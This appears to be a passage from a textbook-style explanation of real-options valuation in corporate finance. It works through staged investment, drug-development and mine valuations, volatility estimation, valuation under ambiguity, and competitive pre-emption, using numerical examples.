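A plant will turn out to be worth 150 or 50, with equal chance, and a buyer has agreed to buy it for 80 if the firm wants to sell. If the plant is worth 50, the firm sells and is 30 better off. This happens half the time, so the right to sell adds 15 to the plant's average value of 100. If the outcomes are 180 and 20, the average is still 100 but the right adds 30. A plant that costs 110 to build is therefore a good investment only with the buyer's agreement.

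The value of the right to sell depends on the resale price when things have gone badly. Unless a contract fixes that price, it may be much lower than usual, as it is for a steel plant in a slump. If buyers would pay 80 in good times but only 55 when the plant is worth 50, the right to sell adds just 2.5.

### Options on options

The trial in the first example is a compound option, an option that gives its holder another option when exercised. Paying 20 buys the right to pay 80 later. To value a chain of such rights, the firm works backwards from the last one, as in a binomial tree.

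In the McDonald and Siegel model, too, being able to pay in instalments adds no value by itself. Suppose a project costs 100 and the firm should invest once the project is worth 200. Now suppose the firm can instead pay 50 for each half whenever it likes, and each half takes no time to build. It should still wait until the project is worth 200 and then pay for both halves on the same day, because paying for the first half early would bring no information or income. But if the firm has already built the first half for some reason, it should pay for the second as soon as the project is worth 100, even though that value would not have justified starting the project.

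In a 1987 paper, Saman Majd and Robert Pindyck modelled investment in projects that take time to build. The firm can spend only up to a fixed amount each year. It can pause and resume at no cost, but it can't recover what it has spent. The value of a finished project moves randomly. At every moment the firm should spend at the maximum rate if that value is above a threshold, and otherwise spend nothing. The threshold falls as less work remains. The firm also earns no income from the project until it is finished, which makes the project worth less at the start. If a finished plant pays out 4% of its value a year, one that would be worth 100 today is worth only 79 to a firm that will receive it in six years.

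Majd and Pindyck found that even with moderate uncertainty, the NPV rule can lead firms to invest far too much in projects that take a long time to build. But long construction also gives firms a reason to start early, which can reverse the usual effect of uncertainty on investment. Marmer and Slade (2018) examine this possibility in *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build*, using the opening dates of American copper mines.

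Sometimes the main uncertainty is the cost, and the firm can learn it only by building, as with a new kind of reactor. Pindyck analyses such cases in a later paper, using nuclear power stations in the 1980s as the example. He separates this uncertainty from changes in the prices of labour and materials, which happen whether or not the firm builds. Suppose a finished plant would be worth 100. The first phase costs 40, and the firm then learns that the rest will cost either 10 or 130, with equal chance. The expected total cost is 110, so the NPV is −10. But if the firm can stop when the rest will cost 130, it spends 40 for an even chance of gaining 90, so the project is worth 5.

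### A drug company valued stage by stage

Drug development is the standard application, because regulators require the stages and most candidates fail. In *Valuation of a Biotechnology Firm*, Kellogg, Charnes and Demirer valued Agouron Pharmaceuticals on five dates between 1994 and 1996, when it had no drug on the market. Kellogg and Charnes published the work in 2000 as *Real-Options Valuation for a Biotechnology Company*. The valuation assumed the following costs and odds for an average drug, taken from a 1997 study by Stewart Myers and C. D. Howe. The last column is calculated from the one before it.

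| Stage | Cost, $ million | Years | Chance of passing | Chance that the drug fails here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 2.2 | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 13.8 | 3 | 90% | 6% |
| Phase I, safety in a few people | 2.8 | 1 | 75% | 13.5% |
| Phase II, first evidence that it works | 6.4 | 2 | 50% | 20% |
| Phase III, large trials | 18.1 | 3 | 85% | 3% |
| Review by the regulator | 3.3 | 3 | 75% | 4% |

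About 13% of the molecules that start discovery reach the market. Of those, 60% are average sellers, 10% are breakthroughs with peak sales of $1.3 billion a year, and the other three classes account for 10% each.

If the firm stops paying as soon as a drug fails, a molecule at the start of discovery is worth $805,000. A firm that had to pay for every stage whatever happened would spend $31.4 million in present value for a 13% chance of a drug worth $114 million on average, and would lose about $16.7 million. The right to stop is therefore worth about $17.5 million, more than 20 times the molecule's value. The molecule would be worth nothing if a breakthrough drug were worth just over a tenth less.

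Some stages give much more information per dollar than others. Phase II costs $6.4 million and stops half of the drugs that reach it, while the laboratory and animal tests cost more than twice as much and stop a tenth of the drugs tested. Staging would be worth more if firms could run Phase II first, but nobody may give a drug to patients before those tests are done.

Kellogg and colleagues also value the company with a binomial tree, in which the firm pays each year's research bill to continue to the next year. They include a growth option, the right to develop a second molecule after the first. At one point late in the tree, the drug will be worth either $2,157 million or $1,277 million a year later, with weights of 0.573 and 0.427. The weighted average, discounted at 7%, is $1,659 million, and the firm must pay $1.6 million to continue.

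The tree gives values only 2% to 19% above those from the simpler method because nearly all the value of flexibility comes from stopping drugs that fail. Once a drug is close to approval, the remaining costs are so small compared with almost anything it could earn that the firm would hardly ever stop because the market had weakened. The growth option adds little because a new research project is worth so little.

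The simpler method is close to what drug companies call risk-adjusted NPV, which multiplies each future cost and receipt by the chance that the programme gets that far. WIPO's *Intellectual Property Valuation in Biotechnology and Pharmaceuticals* calls this method popular and presents real options as a complement, mainly for drugs in early and middle stages. Risk-adjusted NPV already counts the money saved when a trial fails, but it leaves out the choice to stop a drug that works. In the example of the perfect trial, suppose a successful project will be worth either 560 or 40, with equal probability, and the firm learns which before paying the 80. The average is still 300, but the project is now worth 52 instead of 46 because the firm won't pay 80 for something worth 40.

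Agouron's share price is a rough check on the method. In October 1994 the simpler method gave $5.70 a share and the market price was $5.63. By December 1996, when the company said it was applying for approval of its HIV drug Viracept, the method gave $15.05 and the shares cost $33.88. The average odds no longer fitted Viracept. The model allowed eight years from the start of Phase II to launch, but Viracept took less than two. The model also gave an 80% chance that peak sales would stay under $100 million a year, but Viracept sold over $400 million in its first full year. When the model assumed shorter times, better odds and higher sales, its results for the last two dates came within 20% of the share price. This is weak support for the method, because the new assumptions were chosen after it was known how well Viracept had done.

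### A mine that can close and reopen

A firm seldom restarts a drug programme it has stopped, but a mine owner can close a mine when prices are low and reopen it later. *Evaluating Natural Resource Investments* (Brennan and Schwartz, 1985) gives the classic model, in which a mine has a limited stock of ore and sells it at a price that moves randomly. At any time the owner can run the mine, close it and pay for its upkeep, or abandon it for good.

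The model becomes simple enough to solve by hand if the ore never runs out. Suppose a mine earns revenue of $P$ a year and costs 100 a year to run. Closing it is free, upkeep while it is closed costs 5 a year, and reopening costs 125. Volatility is 20% and the interest and payout rates are 4%, as before. Leaving out abandonment for now, the two values are

$$\text{closed} = AP^2 - 125, \qquad \text{open} = 25P - 2500 + \frac{B}{P}.$$

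The 125 is the present value of paying for upkeep for ever, and 2,500 is the present value of the running costs. $AP^2$ is the value of the right to reopen, and $B/P$ is the value of the right to close. The powers 2 and −1 are the two roots of the quadratic from the investment model. The investment model did not use the negative root, but it is needed here because the right to close becomes more valuable as revenue falls.

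Value matching and smooth pasting must now hold at two prices, the revenue $H$ at which the owner reopens and the revenue $L$ at which the owner closes. That gives four equations for four unknowns. Write $x$ for $H/L$, $K$ for the cost of reopening and $c$ for the yearly saving from closing, which is 95 here. With these rates and this volatility, the equations reduce to

$$\frac{(x-1)^3}{4x^2+x+1} = \frac{0.04\,K}{c}, \qquad L = 2c\,\frac{x^2+x+1}{4x^2+x+1}.$$

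The right side of the first equation is 5/95, or 1/19, so $x$ is 2. The owner should close the mine when revenue falls to 70 and reopen it when revenue gets back to 140. An owner who simply compared revenue with costs would close it below 95 and reopen it above 100.

At revenue of 100, a mine that had to run forever would be worth nothing, since on average it would only cover its costs. With the right to close and reopen, it is worth 700. If the owner can also abandon the mine and stop paying for upkeep, it is worth 719, and the owner should abandon a closed mine when revenue drops to about 23.

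In the full model the owner can hedge with copper futures, so the valuation doesn't need a forecast of the copper price. The closing and reopening prices also depend on how much ore is left, so Brennan and Schwartz solved the equations on a grid by finite differences. Owners of gold mines behave broadly as the model predicts, though the state of their other mines also affects what they do.

### Why temporary shocks have lasting effects

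Because of the gap between the two prices, the current price alone does not determine whether a mine is open. At revenue of 100, a mine that was open last year should stay open, and an identical mine that was closed should stay closed. If revenue rises to 150 and then returns to 100, closed mines reopen and stay open. This persistence of an effect after its cause has gone is called hysteresis.

*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) applies the idea to any firm that must pay to enter a market. It treats an idle firm and an active firm as call options on each other, since each can turn into the other at a cost. In the central example, a firm spends 1 a year on running costs and 4 to enter, with an interest rate of 2.5% and volatility of 10%. The textbook rule is to enter when the price is above 1.10, which covers the running cost plus interest on the entry cost, and to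 leave when it is below 1.00. In Dixit's model, the firm should wait to enter until the price reaches 1.47 and stay until it falls to 0.77.

Dixit found the effect significant even when the entry cost is small, and the mine formula shows why. These figures are for a firm that spends 100 a year on running costs and can leave for free.

| Entry cost | Textbook entry price | Best entry price | Best exit price |
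|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 101 | 123 | 83 |
| 100 | 104 | 142 | 75 |
| 500 | 120 | 195 | 65 |

An entry cost of 25, which is three months of running costs, opens a gap of 40 between the two prices. Making the cost 20 times as large only about triples the gap, because the formula cubes the gap. When the gap is small, its cube is tiny, so even a very small cost produces a noticeable gap.

Economists used this argument to explain American trade in the 1980s. Foreign firms entered the American market when the dollar was strong, and many stayed after it fell because they had already paid for distribution networks and would have had to pay again to return. Dixit observed more generally in *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992) that firms wait until prices are well above average cost before they invest, then stay for long periods while losing money. Tauer used the model in *When to Get In and Out of Dairy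 Farming* (2006) to estimate that starting a 500-cow dairy farm in New York makes sense at a milk price of $17.52 per hundred pounds.

A firm can be right to keep operating at a loss if returning later would be expensive, though it may look as if it is making the mistake of staying because of what it has already spent. In the last row of the table, at revenue of 70, the firm loses 30 a year, yet staying is worth 295 and leaving is worth 290, because coming back would cost 500. If it could return for free, it should leave as soon as revenue fell below 100, however much it had paid to enter the first time. Judging whether a firm's persistence makes sense therefore requires knowing what re-entry would cost now.

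By contrast, Weeds (1999), in *Reverse Hysteresis*, models a research project in which success arrives at random, and finds that a firm may do best to abandon it quickly as profitability declines, sometimes while the project still has positive expected profits. One reason is that the firm can make the discovery only once. If it continues in a weak market, it may succeed when the discovery is worth little, so it can be better to stop and try again when the market recovers.

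### Two common errors

The first error is to value each option separately and add up the results. At revenue of 100, the mine is worth nothing if it has to run forever. If the owner's only option is to close it permanently, that option adds 625 and is best used when revenue falls to 50. The option to close and reopen it adds 700 on its own. Adding the two gives 1,325, but the mine with both options is worth 719. Both options protect the owner from the same low prices, so an owner who has one gains little from the other.

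The values of options that pay off in different circumstances add up. Suppose the firm can sell the plant that will be worth 180 or 20 for 80, and can also build a second, identical plant for 130 once it knows the outcome. The right to sell adds 30 and the right to expand adds 25. With both rights the plant is worth 155, which is its value of 100 without them plus the two gains, because the firm never wants to use both. The safest method is to put all the rights into one tree or simulation and value them together. Çetinkaya and Thiele report a 2004 proposal by Alexander van Putten and Ian MacMillan to add NPV, an adjusted option value and an abandonment value. That sum counts the gains from abandoning twice if the option value already includes them.

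The second error is to assume that managers will stop failed projects. The staged project with the perfect trial is worth 46 if the firm drops every failure. If managers continue with half of the failures, it is worth 18, and if they always continue, it is worth −10 again. The drug example has less room for error. If the firm kept paying for one failed drug in 20 through all the remaining stages, the whole $805,000 would be gone.

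Managers may also have fewer chances to abandon projects than to build on them. The option to abandon was rare in the Busby and Pitts survey, but 54 per cent of the finance officers said more than three-fifths of their projects could lead to further growth. Outsiders may not find out when a firm abandons a project. Kellogg and colleagues note that companies rarely announced that they had abandoned a drug, so the valuations of Agouron that they made for dates between annual reports may include projects the company had already abandoned.

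A better valuation uses the chance that the firm will actually stop the project, which depends on who decides. A manager whose career depends on the project is less likely to stop it than an outsider who must approve the next payment. Small drug companies often have such an outsider, because a larger partner pays them when each agreed phase begins.

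## How to choose the inputs, and what to do without reliable probabilities

The examples so far used given figures, but in practice somebody has to choose them, often the same manager who wants the project to go ahead. A valuation needs six inputs: the project's present value, its cost, the interest rate, the time before the right ends, the payout rate and the volatility. Contractors can usually estimate the cost, the interest rate comes from government bonds, and the lease or patent sets the end date. The present value, payout rate and volatility leave much more room for judgement.

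### Where the volatility comes from

Volatility can be estimated from past prices. The analyst multiplies the standard deviation of monthly proportional price changes by the square root of 12, so a monthly figure of 5.8% gives 20% a year. Volatility can also be estimated from the prices of traded options. Every other input to the price of a share option is public, so the analyst can find the volatility at which the formula reproduces the market price. This implied volatility reflects what traders expect from now on.

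Volatility estimated from past prices can differ from the volatility implied by option prices. Borison (2003), in *Real Options Analysis*, found that the volatility of Newfield, a listed American gas producer, was 20% to 25% based on past prices and 25% to 30% based on options. He settled on 25%. But Newfield's longest option ran for seven months, and he wanted to value a right lasting two years. Ryan Kellogg's study of Texas oil drillers found that implied volatility explained their behaviour better than volatility estimated from past prices.

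Both figures describe something that people trade, and the project may behave differently. A single project usually varies more than the company as a whole, because the ups and downs of a company's projects partly cancel. But debt makes a company's shares vary more than its assets. Running costs make a project vary more than the price of its product. If a plant's future sales are worth 200 and its running costs 100, the plant is worth 100, and a 10% fall in the product's price cuts its value by 20%. An analyst who used the price's volatility for this plant would enter half the right number.

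Many projects resemble no traded asset, so analysts estimate their volatility by simulation. A 2001 handbook by Tom Copeland and Vladimir Antikarov recommends drawing random prices and costs for every year of the project's life and calculating, in each run, the project's value one year from now. The standard deviation of the first year's growth in value then serves as the volatility. Smith (2005), in *Alternative Approaches for Solving Real-Options Problems*, showed that this figure is often far too high, because each run includes the uncertainty of the project's whole life and the method treats all of it as if it were resolved in the first year. Suppose a project pays once, in four years, and the forecast of that payment has a volatility of 20% a year. Over four years, those changes combine to a standard deviation of about 40%, so the method gives a volatility of 40%, twice the true one.

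Smith's own example was an oil field worth $404 million. After five years the owner could buy out a partner's 25% share for $40 million or sell its own share for $100 million. The handbook's method gave a volatility of 46.6%, which made these rights worth $40.9 million. Smith instead searched for the volatility that reproduced the spread of the field's total value across the simulated runs. He found 25.5%, which made the rights worth $19.7 million.

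Brandão, Dyer and Hahn (2005) accepted the criticism of their original valuation and corrected the method in *Response to Comments on Brandão et al. (2005)*. They let only the first year's cash flow vary at random and set later cash flows to what the firm would expect after seeing the first, which gave a volatility of 27.9%. They also found that volatility can change over a project's life. In a version where costs grew and the oil price did not, it rose from 31.8% in the first year to 45.6% in the tenth, because costs took up a growing share of revenue.

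### What a wrong volatility costs

Suppose the true volatility is 20% but the analyst enters 40%, as the handbook's method would for the project that pays in four years. With interest and payout rates of 4%, this raises the threshold in the earlier table from 2.00 to 3.73 times the cost. A firm whose project costs 100 and is already worth 200 should build today and gain 100. Using the wrong volatility, it instead waits until the project is worth 373. There is a 46% chance that the project never reaches that value, and waiting for it is worth only 78.

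In the reverse case, the true volatility is 40% and the analyst enters 20%. The firm builds at 200 and gains 100, but gives up a right worth 116. So entering double the true volatility costs the firm about 22% of what it could have had, and entering half costs about 14%.

A firm that badly overestimates volatility can do worse with real options analysis than with the plain NPV rule. For example, when the true volatility is 20% and the analyst enters 40%, the NPV rule gives a better result for any project already worth between 137 and 373.

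The error matters more when a firm is buying the right. By the same table, a firm that thinks volatility is 40% would pay up to 45 for the right to a project that costs 100 and is worth 100. If it pays that much and the true volatility is 20%, it overpays by 20, then loses about 5 more by waiting too long.

### Wandering or returning to normal

The analyst must also choose whether to model a price as wandering freely or as reverting to a normal level, because the same volatility implies different long-run uncertainty in the two cases. If the oil price wanders with a volatility of 20%, the standard deviation of its proportional change over nine years is about 60%. If it also closes a quarter of its gap from the normal level each year, the standard deviation levels off at about 26%. Monthly price changes look much the same either way, so a volatility measured over months can greatly overstate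 the uncertainty over a decade if the price reverts.

An analyst can test whether a price follows a random walk or reverts to a mean by comparing the variance of its changes over different periods. In a random walk, the variance of four-year changes is four times that of one-year changes, and with mean reversion the ratio is lower. But 20 years of prices contain only five separate four-year changes, so the test is weak. Often the best an analyst can do is run both models and see whether the decision changes.

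Copeland and Antikarov argue that the question doesn't matter. They cite Paul Samuelson's proof that properly anticipated prices fluctuate randomly, and conclude that a project's value does too, however irregular its cash flows. But the proof applies to the total return, which includes income as well as changes in value. When the oil price is unusually high, an oil field earns its owner a lot of income while its value is likely to fall. A firm that holds only the right to develop the field gets none of that income, so it has to take the expected fall into account.

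### Replicating the right or choosing a discount rate

Suppose a project is worth 100 today and will be worth either 150 or 70 in a year, with equal probability. Its average value next year is 110, so investors earn an average of 10% on it, while a safe loan earns 4%. A firm has the right to buy the project next year for 110, so it will gain either 40 or nothing. Averaging these two gains and discounting at the project's 10% gives 18.2.

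If people can trade shares in the project, 18.2 is too much to pay for the right, because the firm could get the same payoffs for 16.35. It would buy half the project for 50, borrowing 33.65 of that. Next year it would owe 35 and its half would be worth 75 or 35, leaving it with 40 or nothing, just as the right would. This combination of shares and borrowing is called a replicating portfolio.

The 10% rate is too low because the right is riskier than the project. An average payoff of 20 on a value of 16.35 is a return of 22%. The correct rate also changes whenever the project's value moves, so no single rate stays correct.

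Most firms can't buy a share in their own project, but they can often trade one of its risks. Smith therefore prefers to adjust each uncertain quantity for risk separately and discount everything at the safe rate. The original valuation of the oil field assumed that the oil price grew by 3% a year and costs by 2%, and discounted both at 10%. Smith assumed that long-term oil futures were flat, which implies zero growth in the oil price after adjusting for risk, and discounted at 5%. This gives distant revenue somewhat more weight and distant costs much more, because the 10% rate had treated costs as if they were as risky as oil. The field's value fell from $404 million to $392 million.

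You can also calculate the payout rate from futures prices. If the interest rate is 5% and the futures price for next year equals today's price, the payout rate is 5%. If the futures price is 3% lower, the payout rate is about 8%.

### Borison's five methods

*Real Options Analysis* (Borison, 2005) compares five methods that academics and consultants recommend. The 2003 draft applies all five to one case, in which a company can buy and develop a gas field for $175 million or pay $20 million for the right to do so in two years. The values below are in millions of dollars, before subtracting those costs.

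| Method | Source of the inputs | Field | Right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Share price of a similar listed company | 157 | 19 | Neither |
| Subjective | The analyst's own estimates, in the same formula | 225 | 71 | Buy the right |
| Marketed asset disclaimer | The project's own NPV, as if it were a market price | 322 | 113 | Buy the field |
| Revised classic | Market prices or expert judgement, whichever suits the main risk | 474 | 300 | Buy the field |
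| Integrated | Market prices for the gas price, expert judgement for the amount of gas | 225 | 125 | Buy the right |

Borison objects to the classic method because no listed company's share price moves in step with the value of a single gas field. A textile mill might lose value when the shares of other mills rise, if they rise because those mills are gaining at its expense. He also thinks the subjective method is inconsistent, because it assumes that a matching traded asset exists but doesn't use its price.

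Borison calls Copeland and Antikarov's method, the marketed asset disclaimer, consistent but cut off from the market. He says a company drilling for an unknown number of IBM share certificates would look up the share price, not build a model of IBM's business. Under the revised classic method, the analyst must label the whole project as either market risk or private risk, though most projects have both. Borison labelled the gas field private and discounted at the risk-free rate of 3% instead of 13%. The forecasts are the same, so this change accounts for the whole rise in the field's value from 322 to 474.

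Borison prefers the integrated method, which Smith and Nau (1995) developed in *Valuing Risky Projects*. It uses market prices for the risks a firm can hedge and its experts' judgement for the rest. This method takes the most work, and he accepts the revised classic method when one kind of risk dominates and a rough answer is enough.

In the same journal issue, Copeland and Antikarov (2005) set out their method again in *Real Options: Meeting the Georgetown Challenge*, as a four-step process that starts from the ordinary NPV. Their main defence is that NPV already relies on comparable traded assets to find a discount rate, so the option valuation assumes nothing more. *Real Options Analysis and the Assumptions of Corporate Finance* makes the same argument. This is reasonable for a manager who already trusts the NPV, but the NPV may still be wrong, and any error in it leads to a larger percentage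 error in the value of the right. In the subjective row, cutting the field's value by 10% cuts the value of the right by 25%.

Smith objects more narrowly that modelling only the project's value may not work for a right to delay, because an owner who isn't yet producing may not learn how operating costs are changing. The approach works for a right to buy more of the project or sell out of it.

Smith and Nau showed that option pricing and decision analysis must agree when analysts apply both correctly, so Borison's spread of answers reflects different inputs and assumptions. The first two rows use the same formula, but the volatility is 25% in one and 30% in the other. That difference alone would raise the value of the right from 19 to 23, and the change in the field's value alone would raise it to 67.

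Both rows also set the payout rate to zero. In the third row's forecasts, the field is worth 322 if production starts at once and 268 if it starts two years later, which implies a payout rate of about 9% a year. At that rate, the right in the subjective row is worth 42 instead of 71, and the best choice is to buy the field now.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

For a new technology with no track record, a firm may have neither a market price nor an expert whose probabilities it trusts. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from this situation, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty or ambiguity. Many people dislike ambiguity. In Daniel Ellsberg's experiment, people can bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, or from one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and most choose the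 first.

The usual model assumes that such a person is cautious, considering a range of probabilities and judging each plan by the one that is worst for it. *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, working paper 2002, journal article 2007) applied this model to investment, using an example much like the widget factory. These are the factory's values when the firm is unsure how likely the price is to rise.

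| Chance that the price rises | Build now | Wait | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 600 | 773 | 173 |
| 40% to 60% | 400 | 618 | 218 |
| 30% to 70% | 200 | 464 | 264 |

More ambiguity makes the opportunity worth less, whereas more risk makes it worth more, but both increase the gain from waiting. A firm that builds now bears the full effect if the price is more likely to fall than it thought, while a firm that waits loses only some of its chance of a good outcome.

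The same happens when income keeps varying indefinitely. In the standard case, with a volatility of 20% and rates of 4%, the firm should build when first-year income reaches 8% of the cost. If it fears that income could grow by up to two percentage points a year less than its best estimate, it should wait until first-year income reaches about 9.5% of the cost. For a project that costs 100 and would be worth 100 on the best estimate, this fear reduces the value of the right to invest from 25 to about 5.

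In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (2004, journal version 2011), Miao and Wang found that ambiguity can also shorten the wait. In their example, an investor can pay 145 for a project whose value is 100 today and rises or falls by half in each of two periods. Money received one period later is worth a fifth as much, an extreme discount that keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose the value has risen to 150. Investing now gains 5. Waiting gives an even chance of gaining 80, which is worth 8 today, so the investor waits. If the chance of a rise could be as low as a quarter and the investor assumes the worst, waiting is worth only 4, so the investor takes the 5.

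The two results differ because of what happens after the investment. Miao and Wang's investor receives a known value on investing, so only waiting is ambiguous. Nishimura and Ozaki's firm builds a factory and then faces a market it doesn't understand. An ambiguity-averse owner should therefore hurry to sell a patent for a fixed sum but hesitate to build a factory that uses it. Miao and Wang show that the plain NPV rule can be best when the ambiguity about waiting is extreme. They also find that a firm may stay in a losing business because it is even less sure what it would get by leaving. Later, Delaney studied projects that start operating some time after the firm invests, and Wu and Hu (2024) added the firm's financing.

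These models don't specify how wide the firm's range of probabilities should be, and the answer depends on that width. In *Robust Investment Decisions and The Value of Waiting to Invest*, the worst-case growth rate replaces the estimated one, and the calculation then proceeds as if there were no ambiguity. The firm's best estimate therefore has no influence, and a firm that assumes a bad enough worst case will never build anything.

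It is often easier to ask how likely something would have to be for the decision to change. In the widget example, building now beats waiting only if the chance of a price rise is above 88%. A firm that is sure only that the chance is below 88% can decide to wait without choosing a range or a worst case. If the threshold were 52%, the firm's decision would depend on an estimate it doesn't have.

### Signs of a misused valuation

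Because the inputs leave so much room for judgment, a real-options valuation can make almost any project look worthwhile. *The Promise and Peril of Real Options* examines the claim that many otherwise unjustified investments and acquisitions become worthwhile once their options are counted, and considers what conditions those options must meet to have value. *Real options analysis and strategic decision making* (Bowman and Moskowitz, 2001) uses a case in which the drug company Merck justified a research project with real options to show how the assumptions of standard option models can cause problems.

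The most common warning sign is a volatility chosen to make the project look worthwhile. Suppose a firm can pay 30 for a permanent licence to build a plant that costs 100 and would be worth 80 today. With interest and payout rates of 4%, the licence is worth 16 at a volatility of 20% and 33 at 40%. It is worth at least 30 only if volatility is above about 36%. Anyone judging such a proposal should first ask for this break-even figure, then for evidence that volatility is that high. A listed company in the same business with a volatility of 25% would be evidence against so high a figure, unless the plant is clearly riskier than the company.

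Another sign is that nobody has said when the firm would exercise the right. The value of 33 assumes that the firm will wait to build until the plant is worth 373. If the managers would build at 150, or have never discussed it, the 33 is the value of a plan nobody intends to follow. A proposal should state the price or result that would make the firm go ahead, the one that would make it give up, and the date by which it will decide.

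Finally, the proposal should name a source of new information, such as a trial result, a competitor's launch, a regulator's ruling or a published price, and state what it costs to get that information. "The market will become clearer" is not enough, because it leaves out what the firm will know next year that it doesn't know now.

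## When waiting is the wrong choice

For the widget firm, waiting is worth 773 and building now is worth 600, so it should build at once if it has more than about a 22% chance of losing the market to a rival during the year. That calculation treats the rival as a fixed risk, like a flood. But a rival is usually another firm facing the same choice, and how soon it acts depends on how soon it expects the first firm to act.

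### Two firms with the same right

Suppose two firms could each build the widget factory, but the market has room for only one. If both wait and the price rises, each has an even chance of building first, so waiting is worth half of 773, or about 386, to each. A firm that builds today while the other waits gets 600. Each firm therefore wants to go first, though together they would do better to wait and then toss a coin. Economists call it pre-emption when a rival takes an opportunity while its holder waits. Here pre-emption costs the two firms a combined 173, which is the whole option value. If both build today and split the sales, each loses 500.

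Pre-emption destroys less value when the market will later have room for a second firm. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues, 2010) describes the standard model of this case, which Frank Smets developed in 1991 and Dixit and Pindyck simplified. Two identical firms can each pay 100 to enter a new market. A firm alone in the market has a plant worth $V$, and if both enter, each plant is worth $V/2$. With interest and payout rates of 4% and a volatility of 20%, a firm with no rival would wait until $V$ reached 200.

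The solution works backwards from the second firm's entry. Once one firm is in, the other has nobody left to race, so it waits until its own plant would be worth twice the cost, which happens when $V$ is 400. Until then, its right to build is worth $100\,(V/400)^2$, or $V^2/1600$. The leader gains $V-100$ today, but its plant's value will fall from 400 to 200 when the follower enters. The present value of that loss is $200\,(V/400)^2$, or $V^2/800$.

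| $V$ | Value of entering first, now | Value of being second |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2 | 9 |
| 133 | 11 | 11 |
| 200 | 50 | 25 |
| 300 | 88 | 56 |

Neither firm can wait until $V$ reaches 200, because the other would enter at 199. Knowing this, the first would enter at 198, and so on down to 133. At 133, going first and going second are both worth 11, and below that it is better to let the other firm go first. If one firm were certain of going first, it would wait until 200, and its right would be worth 22 when $V$ was 133. The race therefore halves the leader's value without making the follower better off.

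Waiting still has some option value for the leader despite the rival. The leader's NPV, allowing for the follower's later arrival, is zero when $V$ is 117, but it waits until $V$ reaches 133. Uncertainty also still delays entry. At 40% volatility, the leader enters when $V$ reaches 228, while a firm without a rival would wait until 373.

The threat also depends on how similar the firms are. If the rival's plant would cost 131 or more instead of 100, the rival would not want to go first at any $V$ below 200, so the firm with the lower cost can wait as if it had no rival. Peter Kort and Grzegorz Pawlina found the same pattern in 2006 for firms already in a market. Bart Lambrecht and William Perraudin found that when firms don't know each other's costs and the first to enter takes everything, they invest at a threshold between the NPV rule's and that of a firm with no rivals.

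Going second can be better, for instance if the follower can learn from the leader's mistakes. Both firms may then wait too long, each hoping the other will go first. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues cite work by Tom Cottrell and Gordon Sick, who found that managers often overestimate the advantage of going first and so invest too early. Managers who want to hurry because of competitors should be able to say what their firm would lose by entering second.

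### An industry with many competitors

*Investment in Competitive Equilibrium* (Leahy, 1993) models the opposite extreme from a lone firm, an industry of countless tiny, identical firms. Each can add a little capacity at any time for the same cost. When the product's price gets high enough, firms enter, and their output stops the price from rising further.

Suppose a plant costs 100 and earns the product's price each year, with the same rates and volatility as before. A lone firm that took price movements as given would invest when the price reached 8. Leahy shows that competing firms also invest at 8, even though their entry keeps the price from rising above that level.

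This happens because two mistakes cancel out. A firm that ignores future entrants thinks a plant is worth 200 when the price is 8, but it is worth only 100, because the price can fall from there but cannot rise. The firm also thinks its right to wait is worth 100, but that right is worth nothing, because anyone else can enter. Since it overestimates both by 100, it acts at the right time. A similar cancellation explains the bad news principle.

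So option value is zero in Leahy's industry, but uncertainty still doubles the price at which firms enter. A firm that entered at a price of 4, where income just covers interest on the plant's cost, would own a plant worth only 75. The NPV rule works here, provided the forecast of future prices allows for new entrants.

Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, fills in the cases between one firm and very many. His firms are identical and add capacity in small amounts, but each is large enough to notice that its new output lowers the price of what it already sells. If a 1% rise in the industry's output lowers the price by $\gamma$ per cent, $n$ firms invest when the price reaches

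$$P^* = \frac{P_c}{1-\gamma/n},$$

where $P_c$ is the price at which firms enter under perfect competition, here 8. The table takes $\gamma$ to be 0.5.

| Number of firms | Price at which they invest | Value of a new plant costing 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.00 | 200 |
| 2 | 10.67 | 133 |
| 5 | 8.89 | 111 |
| 10 | 8.42 | 105 |
| Very many | 8.00 | 100 |

Grenadier concluded that competition drastically erodes the value of waiting, with ten firms enough to remove almost all of it. Kerry Back and Dirk Paulsen objected in 2009 that his firms commit at the start to a plan that responds to demand but never to one another. If one firm built far too much, the others would keep adding plants at a loss. Real firms would cut back, so each firm has a reason to build early and force its rivals to build less. Back and Paulsen could show only that the perfectly competitive outcome survives when firms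 react to one another. Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, later found strategies in which firms react that support Grenadier's thresholds, and others that support competitive or collusive ones. The bottom row of the table is therefore more secure than the rows for two, five or ten firms.

*An Equilibrium Model of Investment Under Uncertainty* (Novy-Marx, 2007) models firms that differ in size and finds that competition does not remove the value of waiting, so firms turn down some projects with a positive NPV. To expand, a firm must scrap its existing assets, give up the income from them and pay a cost that rises faster than the size of the new plant. Firms therefore expand rarely and in large jumps, and the smallest firm is always the next to expand.

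The results differ because the models make different assumptions about who can take an opportunity. In Leahy's and Grenadier's industries, anyone can build the next plant at the same cost, so a profitable opportunity doesn't last. In Novy-Marx's model, each opportunity belongs to one owner. Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009) explain the argument with property, where no two locations are perfect substitutes and owners give up different amounts by building. At a 4% interest rate, the owner of a car park that earns 2 a year gives up income worth 50 by building on it, and the owner of a shop that earns 6 gives up income worth 150. When rents have risen enough to justify building on the car park, the shop's owner still prefers to keep the shop, so the two owners don't compete to build first.

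Novy-Marx also disputes what Grenadier's table measures. He regards the extra value in its upper rows as ordinary profit from market power, since a firm with few rivals limits output to keep its price up. If he is right, the table doesn't show competition destroying option value, because its identical firms had no option value to begin with.

### Projects that take years to build

A firm that waits for good news may then need years to build, and it misses the income in the meantime. Uncertainty usually makes firms delay investment, but in 1996 Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed that construction time can make them invest sooner instead. In their model, a firm commits the whole cost when it starts, has to wait for the plant to be finished, and can then abandon it if the market is bad.

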